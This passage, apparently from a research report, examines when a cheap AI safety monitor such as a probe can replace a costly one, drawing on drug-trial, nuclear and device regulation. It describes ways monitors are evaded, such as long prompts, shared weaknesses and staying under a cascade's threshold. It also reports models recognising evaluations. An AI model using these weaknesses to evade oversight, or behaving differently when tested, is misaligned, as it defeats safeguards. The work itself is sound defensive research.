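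Wrong labels can also hide a difference between the monitors. Suppose the costly monitor misses 10% of harmful conversations and the cheap one misses 20%. If 30% of the conversations labelled harmful are really harmless, and neither monitor flags them, they count as misses for both. The measured miss rates are then 37% and 44%. The cheap monitor misses twice as many harmful conversations but appears to miss only 19% more, which is within a margin of 25%. Kramár and colleagues suspect that labelling errors account for some of the poor results in their own comparison.

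Faults in running the test can also make the two monitors look more alike than they are. If a fifth of the conversations time out and the software records them as "not flagged" for both monitors, a true gap of 10 points is measured as 8.

A test may also leave out the cases where the monitors differ. When Cunningham, Wei and colleagues compared a probe with a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, they limited the conversations to 20,000 tokens. The probe would have got the same score even if it failed on every longer conversation.

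### A control that should fail

Drug researchers can check a trial's assay sensitivity by giving a third group of patients a placebo. If the existing drug beats the placebo by about as much as in earlier trials, the trial could detect a difference of that size. If it does not, the finding that the new drug is "as good" means little, because the placebo may have been as good too.

The European Medicines Agency calls this design scientifically ideal but often hard to justify ethically. It may be acceptable for an illness that is temporary or worsens slowly, if researchers can switch the placebo group to a real treatment before lasting harm occurs. If a trial has no placebo group, the agency expects the company to compare it in detail with earlier trials, covering how patients responded to the existing drug, who the patients were, how often the trial departed from its protocol and how much data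 was missing.

An offline test of monitors leaves nobody untreated, so the ethical objection to a placebo does not apply. But the equivalent of a placebo, a monitor that never raises an alarm, is too easy to tell apart from a working one. A deliberately weakened monitor is a better control, provided the developer knows from separate data that it is worse than the costly monitor by about the non-inferiority margin. The developer runs it on the same cases as the other two monitors and requires the test to show that it is worse than the costly one, with the whole confidence interval for the difference below zero. Failing the non-inferiority test is not enough, because every monitor fails when the test is very small.

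The control does not require a larger sample. If the discordance rate is the same, a sample large enough to give an equally good monitor an 80% chance of passing also gives about an 80% chance of detecting a loss as large as the margin.

The deliberately weakened monitor used as a control should be weak in the ways that the cheap monitor might be. It could be a smaller model, for example, or a monitor that reads only the start of each conversation. Deleting one in 50 of the costly monitor's alarms at random is less useful. It produces a loss of known size, but the loss affects easy and hard cases equally, so even a test full of easy cases would reveal it.

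Cunningham, Wei and colleagues ran similar controls when they tested simplified versions of their probe. Versions that read fewer layers, or lacked either of two improvements to the training method, missed more attacks on the same set of about 7,000 exchanges. The test could therefore detect those weaknesses. A control that stopped reading after 20,000 tokens would have scored as well as the full monitor, which would have shown that the test could not detect this weakness.

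Ternovtsii and Bilak (2026), in *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts*, used a control of this kind in research on language model design. They studied models that contain many small subnetworks, called experts, and a router that picks a few of them for each token. They trained models with five versions of one type of router, three times each, and compared their loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next token. With a margin of 0.03, all ten pairs of versions passed an equivalence test. To check that the measurement was fine enough to show a difference, they also tested a standard router of another type as a negative control. Its loss was 0.033 lower than the best of the five, a clearly significant difference.

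This control was a better router, with about five times as many parameters, but it served the same purpose as a weakened one. It was also demanding, because it differed from the others by barely more than the margin. A router that differed by ten times as much would have shown only that the test could detect very large differences.

### When the costly monitor's record is out of date

A placebo group also shows whether the existing drug still works. Without one, researchers have to assume that the drug's effect is about the same now as in the trials that established it, which is called the constancy assumption.

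The case for a costly monitor often rests on early test results that may no longer hold. Anthropic's first classifiers, for example, did well in early red-teaming, but Cunningham, Wei and colleagues later found two new classes of attack that got past them. Suppose a costly monitor caught 90% of attacks when the developer introduced it but catches only 60% of today's. A cheap monitor that also catches 60% is non-inferior, but it does not provide the protection that justified the costly one.

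| What has changed | What the developer has to measure again |
|---|---|
| The monitored model | Both monitors' error rates, after retraining any probe, and how many harmful requests the new model answers |
| The attacks | Both monitors' detection rates, on attacks that neither encountered in training |
| The traffic | Both monitors' thresholds and false-alarm rates on recent harmless conversations, and their detection rates on any type of conversation that has become more common |

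Changing the protected model affects a probe more than a separate classifier, because the probe's weights apply to one particular model's activations. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues compared their probe with the Haiku classifier on Claude Sonnet 4, but their production system protects Claude Sonnet 4.5 and so uses a different probe. The comparison therefore supports the method but did not test the probe in use. The researchers also compared red-teaming results for two classifier systems that protected different Claude models. They expected the difference in models to matter little, because earlier research had found that robustness depended mainly on the classifier. That expectation is more plausible for separate classifiers than for a probe.

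Thresholds need particular care, because false-alarm rates can change even between two sets of cases from one benchmark, as in Gao's AgentDojo experiment.

The software around the monitor can also change the result. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues found that bugs in this software could create a way around the safeguards no matter how good the classifier was. They recommend testing the system end to end.

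*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AI Security Institute, 2026) reports that several properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening, based on the institute's tests of models before release. A comparison of monitors is also less reliable when the agents recognise the test. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic found signs in 43% of audit transcripts that such recognition had shaped a concrete choice by Claude Mythos 5.2.

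Developers can test the costly monitor on current attacks, alongside a system with no monitor, and so measure its benefit, whereas drug researchers often have to assume that a standard treatment's benefit has stayed constant since earlier trials. If developers cannot obtain current attacks, they could follow the European Medicines Agency, which asks for a stricter margin when researchers expect this constancy assumption to fail.

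### Long prompts in the Gemini study

Kramár and colleagues found that a probe that worked well on short prompts could be almost useless on long ones. They trained most of their probes only on short prompts, because training on long ones cost 22 times as much. They then tested the probes on prompts containing large amounts of computer code. The ordinary requests among these long prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

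| Monitor | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Ordinary long requests flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.7% |
| Attention probe | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% |
| Selected probe | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| A probe that uses only the highest-scoring tokens | 9.5% | 0% | 82.1% |

An attention probe learns which tokens matter most and computes a weighted average of their scores. On short attacks, it was only 1.4 points behind Flash. On long ones, it was 82 points behind. (The paper gives the number of long attacks as 1,718 in one place and 436 in another, while the published percentages fit 231. Even with 231 independent attacks, the 95% interval for the gap would start at about 75 points.)

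Developers can fix the problem by training on long prompts or by changing the design, as the researchers did for their selected probe, which looks for the most suspicious short stretch of text. The probe in the last row has the opposite fault, flagging 1.1% of ordinary short requests but 82.1% of ordinary long ones. A developer who tested it only on short prompts would have greatly underestimated its false alarm rate on long ones.

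An average over test sets can hide such a failure. With the weights in the main results, the attention probe's total error was 3.5%, compared with 2.0% for Flash. This shows that the probe was worse, but not that it missed nearly all long attacks. With the lower weight for misses in the appendix, the attention probe missed 92% of long attacks and still had a lower total error than Flash, 0.94% against 1.32%. The misses on long attacks added only about 0.35 points to its total, while its lower false-alarm rates saved a full point. (As with the main results, the published totals do not match the stated weights. With those, the probe's total would be about 2.1% and Flash's 1.6%, which reverses the ranking.)

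Any average also depends on the mix of cases. The next table applies the miss rates from the main results to different mixes of short and long attacks.

| Share of attacks that are long | Attention probe misses | Flash misses | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10.0% | 8.6% | 1.4 |
| 1% | 10.8% | 8.6% | 2.2 |
| 20% | 25.6% | 8.1% | 17.5 |
| 100% | 87.9% | 6.1% | 81.8 |

A developer whose test had 1% long attacks could truthfully report a gap of about 2 points. If long prompts then became common, the gap would grow even though neither monitor had changed. The developer therefore needs a separate margin for each type of conversation that could become common. Attackers can also deliberately create the conditions in the last row by using only the type of conversation that the probe handles worst.

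### Attackers who study the monitor

The comparison with medicine fails here because people can deliberately search for a monitor's weaknesses. Bacteria evolve resistance to drugs through random mutation and selection, but people who want dangerous help from an AI model can try different approaches, notice which ones work and tell others. One reliable weakness is enough for them, even if the monitor does well on the average test case.

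Suppose two monitors each miss 100 of the 1,000 attacks in a fixed test set, a detection rate of 90%. The costly monitor's misses have nothing in common, so getting one request past it does not help an attacker with the next. The cheap monitor's misses all share a feature that attackers can add to any request. Once attackers discover the feature, the cheap monitor catches almost nothing, while the costly one still catches about 90%.

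A fixed set of attacks also tends to overstate the performance of any monitor the attackers were not trying to beat. If red-teamers developed the attacks against language-model classifiers, no one has yet looked for a probe's weaknesses.

In the Gemini study, the selected probe and Flash missed the same number of short attacks. But when a language model rewrote those same attacks to disguise them, the probe missed about twice as many as Flash.

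Skilled attackers could probably do more. Kramár and colleagues first gave a language model up to ten turns per request and told it after each one whether it had got past the monitor. This worked no better than making the first attempt ten times, so they dropped the feedback. The model evidently learned little from its failures, but that is no reason to expect the same of experienced people. The researchers acknowledge that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of attacks that adapt to the defence.

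The first stage of a cascade needs its own test against attackers. In a simple cascade, the system flags a conversation only if both stages do, so it misses every harmful conversation that the first stage misses. If the first stage flags 98% of harmful conversations and the second flags 90% of those, the system catches 88%. If attackers learn to keep 70% of their conversations below the first stage's threshold, the system catches at most 30% of them, however good the second stage is.

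Cunningham, Wei and colleagues set the first threshold in an earlier cascade so that it flagged the vast majority of attacks from internal red-teaming. This is a sensible starting point, but those attacks already existed, so the result does not show how well the first stage would perform against people who target it.

Red-teaming the whole system tests the first stage only indirectly. An attack succeeds only if it gets past every safeguard and still produces a useful answer, so red-teamers find few successful attacks (between 1 and 13 per system in Anthropic's campaigns). If red-teamers attack the first stage alone, the developer can count every harmful conversation that stays below the threshold. This gives far more data, and the developer can set a separate margin for the share of harmful conversations that the first stage must pass on.

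### Monitors with different weaknesses

A cheap monitor can also make a system harder to evade. If a probe and a language model make different mistakes, an attack that gets past one may not get past the other. Whether this helps depends on how the developer combines the two monitors.

| Relation between the monitors' misses | Attacks missed if either monitor can raise the alarm | Attacks missed if both must flag |
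|---|---|---|
| They miss the same attacks | 10% | 10% |
| Their misses are unrelated | 1% | 19% |

When two monitors make different mistakes, letting either one raise the alarm greatly reduces misses, though it also adds false alarms. In a simple cascade, where both must flag, different mistakes reduce false alarms but increase misses. Developers can offset the extra misses by setting the first monitor's threshold low.

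Cunningham, Wei and colleagues found evidence that probes and language models make different mistakes. They had several monitors score the same attacks and measured how similarly each pair ranked them. The Haiku classifier's ranking was closer to that of a second, smaller classifier than to the probe's, even though all three had learned from similar data. Averaging the scores of the probe and the Haiku classifier also stopped more attacks than averaging those of the two classifiers, which takes more compute. In a cascade, the probe screened every conversation and passed some to the Haiku classifier, and the system averaged the two scores for those. This stopped more attacks than the Haiku classifier alone, with about a hundredth of the compute.

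The ranking evidence has two weaknesses. It covers all the attacks, including the many that both monitors caught, so it does not directly show how often they missed the same ones. A monitor could also agree less with the others only because its scores contain more random error. The gain from averaging is better evidence, because random error alone would not produce it.

Both findings come from fixed attacks. An attacker who knows about both monitors can look for requests that both miss, so their mistakes may overlap more under attack than in the test. The results support adding a probe to a costly monitor or running the two as a cascade, but they do not support removing the costly monitor.

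### Matching the red teams

To compare how well two monitors resist attack, a developer needs red teams that try equally hard against both. Dividing the number of successful attacks by the hours or queries used does not fully correct for unequal effort, because red-teamers tend to find the easiest weaknesses first.

Suppose two systems each have four weaknesses, which a team would find after 10, 30, 100 and 300 hours. A team that spends 40 hours on the first system finds two, or one per 20 hours. A team that spends 400 hours on the second finds all four, or one per 100 hours. By that rate, the second system appears five times as secure, although the two are equally weak. Teams should therefore spend the same amount of time on each system. In Anthropic's comparison, the largest testing campaign had 3.5 times as many queries as the smallest.

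The developer can match the two teams' skill by grouping red-teamers by experience and randomly assigning the members of each group to the two systems. Each person should attack only one system, rather than trying both as participants in generic-drug studies do, because people remember what worked. The developer can then try every successful attack on the other system. If most attacks work on both, the monitors share their weaknesses. If many attacks developed against the cheap monitor fail against the costly one, but few attacks developed against the costly monitor fail against the cheap one, the cheap monitor has weaknesses of its own. Both teams also need the best attackers available, as the outside experts' success against Anthropic's two-stage cascade showed.

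Both red teams should also have the same instructions, rewards, tools, number of attempts, and feedback about which attempts the monitor flagged. In the first round, they should not know which monitor they face, so that they have no reason to try harder against one of them. Real attackers may know, especially if the developer has published a description of its safeguards, so a second round should give each team full details of its monitor.

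Even with well-matched teams, few developers will find the roughly 33 complete jailbreaks per system needed to rule out a doubling of the success rate. They could also count partial successes, such as a detailed answer to a single dangerous question, if they decide to do so before the red-teaming starts.

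## Repeated replacements and checks after the switch

A developer will probably replace a monitor more than once, because every new model needs new probes and cheaper designs keep appearing. Suppose the original monitor catches 90% of harmful conversations. The developer replaces it five times, each time allowing a loss of 2 percentage points compared with the monitor being replaced. Detection can fall almost to 80%, and misses can almost double, even though every replacement passed its test.

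A fall of the full 10 points is unlikely, because a monitor that is worse by the whole margin passes only 2.5% of the time. Monitors with smaller losses pass much more often. With 7% discordance and about 5,500 harmful conversations per test, a monitor that is 1 point worse than its predecessor has an 80% chance of passing. The chance that five such monitors in a row all pass is about a third, and detection would then have fallen to 85%. Larger tests make this worse, because monitors with losses closer to the margin become more likely to pass.

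If each new monitor is allowed to miss up to 25% more than the one it replaces, the increases compound, and five replacements can raise the miss rate from 10% to about 30%.

### Biocreep in drug trials

Trial statisticians call this problem biocreep. In *Non-inferiority trials*, D'Agostino, Massaro and Sullivan (2003) describe how a slightly inferior drug becomes the reference for the next generation of trials, and so on until the reference is no better than a placebo. The FDA once made this easier for antibiotics by allowing wider margins at lower cure rates: 10 percentage points if the drugs cured at least 90% of patients, 15 between 80% and 90%, and 20 at 80% or below. Under that scale, cure rates could in principle have fallen from 90% to 80%, then 60%, then 40% in three generations. The FDA later dropped the scale and became stricter about margins because of biocreep.

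*Current issues in non-inferiority trials* (Fleming, 2008) gives an example from antifungal drugs. The first drug was approved in the 1970s after trials with fewer than 100 patients, which gave no reliable evidence that it worked. A second drug matched it. A third, voriconazole, then succeeded in 23.7% of patients, compared with 30.1% for the second. The 95% interval for the difference ran from −12 to −0.1 points, so voriconazole was significantly worse but would have passed with a 15-point margin. An FDA advisory committee found the evidence inadequate. With a lenient margin, voriconazole could have become the reference for a fourth drug.

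*Bio-Creep in Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials* (Everson-Stewart and Emerson, 2010) simulated chains of 11 trials to see how often this would happen. The first trial compared a drug with a placebo, and patients on the placebo had bad outcomes 1.5 times as often as patients on the drug. Each of the next ten trials tested whether a new drug kept at least half of the current reference drug's effect. A drug counted as ineffective if patients on the placebo would have bad outcomes at most 1.1 times as often as patients on the drug.

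| Conditions in the simulated trials | Chains that approved an ineffective drug |
|---|---|
| Each drug's effect stays constant | 0 to 6% |
| The share of patients who can benefit varies randomly | 0 to 13% |
| That share falls steadily from 95% to 45% | 0 to 16% |
| The share falls, and researchers also ignore the uncertainty about the reference's effect | Up to 48% |

The ranges depend mainly on how good the new drugs were and how large the trials were. Everson-Stewart and Emerson conclude that biocreep is rare unless the constancy assumption fails.

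Their main simulations included a safeguard that a developer might not have. A new drug became the reference only if its estimated effect was larger than the current one's, whereas a developer who wants to save money will also adopt a monitor that looks slightly worse. Another result is closer to the developer's situation. In one setting, an ineffective drug was approved in none of the chains when the quality of new drugs stayed the same over time, but in 23% of them when new drugs were typically a little weaker than the current reference. A probe trained on the verdicts of the monitor it replaces may well be a little weaker than that monitor too.

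*A simulation study evaluating bio-creep risk in serial non-inferiority clinical trials* (2015) also used a lenient definition of failure, under which a new drug was harmful if it lost too much of the reference's effect. This definition suits monitors better, and under it the risk could be great even when the constancy assumption held.

Reviews of real trials have found little sign of biocreep. Soonawala, Middelburg and colleagues (2010), in *Efficacy of experimental treatments compared with standard treatments in non-inferiority trials*, combined 175 comparisons from 170 trials. The average was 0.994 (95% interval 0.978 to 1.010), where values above 1 favour the standard treatment. They warn that journals may have published favourable results more often. Beryl and Vach (2011), in *Is there a danger of “biocreep” with non-inferiority trials?*, reduced this problem by tracing registered trials,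 and obtained results for 63 of 74 completed ones. The new treatments were again slightly better on average.

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) looked for biocreep in drug applications from 2002 to 2009 and found no evidence of it, according to FDA Law Blog's *GAO Issues Report on Non-Inferiority Studies* (2010). GAO's *New Drug Approval* (2010) reports that the FDA approved 18 new drugs in that period based on non-inferiority trials.

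These averages may reflect the drugs that companies choose to test more than the protection the tests give. Gladstone and Vach assumed that 69% of new treatments were truly worse than the standard. Using the margins and sample sizes of 174 real trials, they calculated that on average 52% of the treatments that passed would still be worse. Developers choose cheap monitors for their price, so most candidates may well be somewhat worse than the monitor they would replace.

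### Keeping the original as the reference

D'Agostino and colleagues consider biocreep easy to prevent if researchers always compare a new drug with the best existing one. Such comparisons are easier for monitors than for drugs, because a developer can run the original monitor on new test cases without putting anyone at risk. Each candidate then has to come within 2 points of the original, however many replacements came before it. If a later monitor proves better than the original, it should become the reference.

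The alternative is to compare each monitor with its predecessor and limit the total loss, but this takes far more data. Spreading a 2-point limit over five replacements allows each a loss of 0.4 points. With 7% discordance, each test then needs about 34,300 harmful conversations instead of 1,370.

Comparing with the original also becomes harder once a replacement has used up part of the margin. If the current monitor is 1.5 points worse than the original, a successor just as good as the current one has only half a point of margin left, and the test needs about 22,000 cases.

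The risk of error adds up as well. If each of five tests has a 2.5% chance of passing a monitor it should have rejected, the chance of at least one such error is up to 12.5%. Zhang and colleagues suggest dividing a total error rate among the planned releases. At 0.5% per test, the developer needs about 2,040 cases each time, which is still manageable.

All of this works only if the original monitor still runs. The developer has to keep the monitor's weights, instructions, threshold and surrounding software, and check periodically that it gives the same verdicts on a stored set of conversations. If the original is another company's model, that company may withdraw it. A separate classifier is a better long-term reference than a probe, because it can classify conversations with any later model.

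### Testing each subgroup and keeping the old model

A single overall comparison can hide a large loss in one type of conversation. The procedure that Zhang and colleagues propose in *Certifying Model Upgrades* tests every subgroup and keeps the old model unless the new one passes them all:

1. Keep an exact copy of the old model. Define the subgroups, the score, the tolerated loss in each subgroup and the error rate.
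2. Use development data to build and compare candidates, then freeze one of them.
3. Run the old model and the frozen candidate on the same new examples.
4. Run a non-inferiority test in each subgroup. Release the candidate only if it passes every test. Otherwise, keep the old model and end the attempt.
5. Record the result, including failures. A repaired candidate needs new data, or a plan for repeated testing that the developer fixed beforehand.

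As with TOST, the developer does not have to divide the error rate by the number of tests. An unacceptable candidate can pass every test only if it passes by luck in a subgroup where its loss is too large, and the chance of this is at most 5% if each test has a 5% error rate.

Testing several candidates does require the correction described earlier. In a simulation with 100 unacceptable candidates, uncorrected testing led to the release of one 97.5% of the time. Dividing the error rate for each test by 100 reduced this to 3.0%. Alternatively, the developer can rank the candidates beforehand and test them in that order, each at the full error rate, stopping at the first failure.

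More subgroups make it harder for a good monitor to pass. If it has a 90% chance of passing in each of eight independent subgroups, its chance of passing all eight is 43%. Raising that to 80% takes about 2,630 harmful conversations per subgroup, or 21,000 in all, if the margin is 2 points, the error rate is 2.5% and the two monitors disagree on 7% of the conversations. With a 5-point margin, it takes about 3,400 in all.

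In the experiments on handwritten digits, the test sets were too small for any candidate to pass. Zhang and colleagues had only 35 to 37 test examples per digit and tolerated a loss of 3 points. Their cautious formula makes no assumption about how often the two models disagree (the discordance rate). At a 5% error rate, it subtracts about 41 points from the observed difference, so a candidate had to score about 38 points higher than the old model on every digit. That was impossible because the old model was already right about 95% of the time. Under this formula, a candidate that matched the old model on the test would need about 6,700 examples per digit to pass. Methods that use the discordance rate need far fewer.

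For monitors, the subgroups would include categories of harm, languages, long and short prompts, and styles of attack. The developer also needs subgroups of harmless traffic, each with a margin for false alarms. Zhang and colleagues state that their guarantee does not cover undefined subgroups or later changes in the data. This limitation is more serious for monitors because attackers look for types of conversation that the developer did not think of.

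Keeping the old version is also less safe for a monitor. It guarantees protection no worse than the old monitor's, but new attacks may already have made that level inadequate. If the developer replaces the protected model, it cannot keep the old probe and needs a text-based monitor to fall back on until a new probe passes.

### Shadow deployment

From December 1, 2025 to January 1, 2026, Anthropic ran its final system in a shadow deployment, where it scored live traffic without acting on it. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues report that the probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage and that the system flagged 0.05% of all traffic.

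These figures show what the system would cost and how often it would interrupt users, but not how many harmful queries it missed, because nobody knows how many were among the 999,500 it did not flag. Suppose 100 queries in each million are harmful. If the system catches 90 of them, the other 410 flags are false alarms. If it caught only 45, it would raise 455 flags instead of 500, and the flag rate would fall from 0.050% to about 0.046%. Ordinary changes in traffic could easily hide that difference.

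A shadow deployment is more informative if the old monitor runs on the same traffic and reviewers label the conversations that only one of the two flags. Those labels show how many extra attacks the new monitor misses. But the comparison covers only the attacks people are already making. Because the new monitor blocks nothing during the shadow deployment, attackers have no reason to look for a way around it, so its results may get worse once it goes live.

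### Auditing unflagged traffic

After the switch, the developer can run the costly monitor on a random sample of the conversations that the cheap one did not flag. Suppose a service handles a million conversations a day, 100 of them harmful, and the monitors perform as they did in the earlier example with 1,000 harmful conversations. The cheap monitor then misses 11 of the 100 each day, and the costly one would catch 4 of those 11.

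| Per month (30 days) | As in the test | After attackers find a new weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful conversations that the cheap monitor misses | 330 | 660 |
| Of these, in a 1% sample | 3.3 | 6.6 |
| Of these, caught by the costly monitor | 1.2 | 4.2 |

The last column is based on the assumption that the costly monitor catches 90% of the additional misses. Although misses have doubled, the audit finds only about three more a month. Reviewers also have to pick these out from the costly monitor's false alarms, about 150 a month if it wrongly flags 0.05% of the sample.

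The number of conversations in the sample matters more than the percentage. A service with 100 times as much traffic would find about 120 misses a month with a 1% sample. A small service should audit a larger share, and it can probably afford to. At the GPT-4.1 price given earlier, auditing 10,000 queries costs about $2, and auditing all one million costs $223.

The audit cannot find harmful conversations that both monitors miss, which are 7 of every 100 in this example. The developer has to look for those in other ways, such as red-teaming, reports from outside researchers and human review.

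Developers can find more misses with the same number of audits by sampling more heavily from conversations that the cheap monitor scored just below its threshold. Suppose the developer spends half of its 10,000 daily audits on the 1% of unflagged conversations with the highest scores and the other half on the rest. It reads 1 in 2 of the high-scoring conversations and 1 in 198 of the others. To estimate the total number of misses, it counts each miss in the first group as 2 and each miss in the second as 198. Without these weights, the estimate would be wrong because half of the sample comes from only 1% of the unflagged conversations.

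The benefit depends on where the misses are. In the next table, the costly monitor could find 120 misses a month if it read everything.

| Share of these misses among the top 1% of scores | Found per month, simple sample | Found per month, weighted sample | Standard error of estimated total, simple sample | Standard error of estimated total, weighted sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 1.2 | 57 | 109 | 36 |
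| 60% | 1.2 | 36 | 109 | 98 |
| 1% | 1.2 | 1.2 | 109 | 153 |

If nearly all misses have high scores, the weighted sample finds almost 50 times as many and gives a much better estimate of the total. If 40% have low scores, it still finds many more misses to use for retraining, but the estimate hardly improves. If misses are spread evenly over all scores, as in the last row, weighting makes the estimate worse. Attackers who know how to get very low scores would be even harder to find this way, so a substantial part of the audit should always cover low-scoring conversations.

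### Repeated looks and a rule for switching back

A developer will want to check the audit results regularly, but each check is another chance of a false alarm about the monitor itself. If the developer tests each month's results separately at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 1 − 0.95¹², or 46%, even if nothing has changed.

Drug researchers deal with this by dividing the error rate among a planned number of looks at the data. For a trial with one early look, D'Agostino and colleagues recommend a 99.95% interval at that point and a 95.05% interval at the end, so that the two error rates, 0.05% and 4.95%, add up to 5%. Very few treatments would pass at the early look. In a monitor test with 1,370 harmful conversations and a 2-point margin, the cheap monitor would have to appear about 1.5 points better than the costly one to pass halfway through.

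Monitoring after a switch has no planned end, so it needs a test that allows any number of looks. One method compares two explanations of the results so far. In the audit example, the developer expects to find 1.2 misses a month and wants to notice a rise to 4.2. If it has found k misses after t months, the results are

(4.2 / 1.2)ᵏ × e^(−(4.2 − 1.2) × t)

times as likely under the higher rate as under the lower one. The developer acts when this ratio reaches 20. If the true rate is still 1.2, the ratio behaves like a gambler's money in a fair game. Someone who starts with $1 and plays fair games without borrowing has at most a one in 20 chance of ever reaching $20. The chance of a false alarm is therefore at most 5%, however often and for however long the developer looks.

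| Time since the switch | Misses found that trigger action |
|---|---|
| 1 week | 3 |
| 1 month | 5 |
| 2 months | 8 |
| 3 months | 10 |

If the rate really has risen to 4.2, the ratio typically takes about six weeks to reach 20. With a simple random sample ten times as large, it takes four or five days. More misses mean more harm, whether the cheap monitor has become worse or attacks have become more common. To help tell these causes apart, the developer should compare the rise in misses with the number of attacks the cheap monitor catches.

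The developer should decide before the switch what will happen when the limit is reached. After the switch, it will be used to the savings and may find reasons to wait for more data. Before they knew the results, the MASAI researchers likewise fixed the detection rate at which they could stop their trial.

Like the no-detected-harm rule for releases, a rule that brings back the costly monitor only after the audit detects harm lets a developer keep a bad monitor longer by auditing less. The rule therefore also needs a deadline. For example, the costly monitor could return after six months unless the cheap one has passed a new non-inferiority test on current attacks. It could return immediately if red-teamers find an attack that reliably gets past the cheap monitor but not the costly one, or if the developer changes the protected model before a new probe has passed.

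Switching back also takes computing capacity, which the developer may have given up to save money. If the developer cannot run the costly monitor on all traffic at short notice, it can lower the cheap monitor's threshold and send everything that scores above the new threshold to the costly monitor. This helps only if the missed attacks score above the new threshold, so the developer should check whether the misses it has already found do.

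## What standard of proof should govern a replacement

When a developer replaces a monitor, it usually sets the margin, runs the test, judges the result and keeps the savings. Nuclear plant operators, medical device makers and chemical plant owners have a similar conflict of interest when they want to change a safeguard. Their regulators have had to decide what the company must show and who makes the final decision.

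### Nuclear power

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses each nuclear plant based on a safety analysis report, which describes the plant's equipment and procedures and the accidents they should withstand. Under the federal regulation 10 CFR 50.59, *Changes, tests, and experiments*, the operator can change the plant without the NRC's approval unless the change meets any of eight criteria. Four cover "more than a minimal increase" in the frequency of accidents, the likelihood of equipment failures, or the consequences of either. The others cover new types of accident, equipment failures with a new result, changes to the design limits of the barriers that contain radioactive material, and changes to the method of evaluating safety.

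The operator makes this judgment itself. It has to write down its reasons, keep them on record and report its changes to the NRC at least every two years.

Before 1999, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had to approve any change to a nuclear plant that might increase the risk of an accident. The NRC (1999) then began to allow minimal increases without approval, but it was hard to say how large those could be. Its staff had suggested that an accident's estimated consequences could rise by up to 10% of the gap between the current estimate and the regulatory limit. The staff and the industry agreed on the 10%, but the NRC's advisory committee objected that nobody had properly justified it.

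An advantage of the suggestion is that repeated replacements can never raise the miss rate to the highest acceptable level. Suppose a monitor misses 10% of harmful conversations and the highest acceptable miss rate is 20%. The first replacement may add up to 1 point, a tenth of the gap. If it does, the next may add up to 0.9 points, a tenth of the remaining 9. After five replacements, the miss rate is at most 14.1%. With a fixed margin of 2 points per replacement, the miss rate could reach 20% in five.

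The criteria on new kinds of failure would also be useful for monitors. In the Gemini study, the attention probe was nearly as good as Gemini 2.5 Flash on short attacks but missed 88% of long ones. Under a rule like 50.59, a developer would need outside approval to switch to the probe because of this new weakness, whatever the probe's average miss rate. The developer would also need approval to switch from detection rates to AUROC while replacing a monitor, because that would change the method of evaluation.

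For changes that do need approval, the NRC's *An Approach for Using Probabilistic Risk Assessment in Risk-Informed Decisions* (2018) sets numerical limits. The operator uses a model of the plant to estimate how often combinations of failures would damage the reactor core.

| Increase in core damage frequency, per reactor per year | The NRC's position |
|---|---|
| Less than 1 in 1,000,000 | Considers the change, usually without asking for the plant's total risk |
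| 1 in 1,000,000 to 1 in 100,000 | Considers it only if the plant's total is below 1 in 10,000 |
| More than 1 in 100,000 | Does not normally consider it |

The limits for a large early release of radioactive material are ten times stricter.

These limits apply to the total risk as well as to the change. If a plant may already be well above 1 in 10,000, the operator should look for ways to reduce the risk. A limit on the ratio of miss rates does the opposite, allowing more extra misses when the old monitor is poor. A developer following the NRC's approach would have to show both that the new monitor adds few misses and that the total number of harmful conversations it lets through is acceptable.

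The NRC is more lenient than a non-inferiority test in one respect, because it compares the average estimate with the limit, whereas the test uses the unfavourable end of the confidence interval. The operator then has to show that other reasonable assumptions would lead to the same conclusion. The NRC's approach depends on a detailed risk model, which AI developers do not have.

In addition to the numbers, the NRC requires the operator to preserve "defence in depth", meaning several layers of protection that do not all fail for the same reason. This is partly to guard against failures that nobody has foreseen and that are therefore missing from the risk model. It is also a reason to judge a monitor on more than its detection rate. A probe reads the activations of the model it monitors, so an attack that distorts how the model represents a request may defeat both the model's own refusals and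 the probe. A separate classifier is less exposed to this, so replacing it with a probe could weaken the system even if the two had the same detection rate in a test.

The NRC also wants operators to track the combined effect of their changes, which addresses the problem trial statisticians call biocreep. An operator has to report the calculated effect of each earlier change that its risk model does not yet include. After a change, it has to monitor the equipment closely enough to notice deterioration "long before a significant public health issue results". If the evidence is uncertain, the NRC expects a slower, phased introduction.

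The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission chose to allow only small increases in risk, though it said a more generous system would have been possible in theory. Its reasons were that risk estimates are uncertain and that new safety problems keep appearing, even in a mature industry. Those reasons apply more strongly to AI monitors, which have a much shorter record.

The American rules are becoming more flexible. The NRC (2026) has endorsed a risk-based alternative to the 50.59 criteria. Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* reports that a proposal from July 2026 would let operators use risk estimates to show that an increase is minimal. It would also let them change some methods of analysis without approval if they follow a validation programme that the NRC has approved. The NRC would then review the validation process instead of each method. This approach could suit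 probes, which developers have to retrain for each new AI model. An outside body could approve the test procedure once and leave the developer to apply it to each probe.

### Medical devices

In the United States, most medical devices of moderate risk reach the market through the 510(k) process. The manufacturer must show the FDA that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale, the predicate. The two must have the same intended use. If their technology differs, the differences must not raise new kinds of questions about safety or effectiveness, and the manufacturer must provide data showing that the new device is as safe and effective as the predicate. The FDA often decides without a clinical trial.

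The predicate may itself have reached the market by comparison with an older device, in a chain that can go back decades. *The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant* (Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg, 2013) traced one such chain from an implant that its manufacturer recalled in 2010 back through 95 earlier devices. In 2011, a committee of the US Institute of Medicine concluded that the 510(k) process does not generally establish that a device is safe and effective, and recommended replacing the process. In 2023, the FDA proposed instead that manufacturers choose better predicates, for example by avoiding devices that had been recalled because of their design.

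Substantial equivalence for monitors would require more than similar scores. A probe has the same purpose as a language-model monitor but raises new questions, such as whether it still works after an update to the model it reads. The developer would have to answer those with data. The history of the hip implant is also a reason to compare each new monitor with the best earlier one instead of its immediate predecessor.

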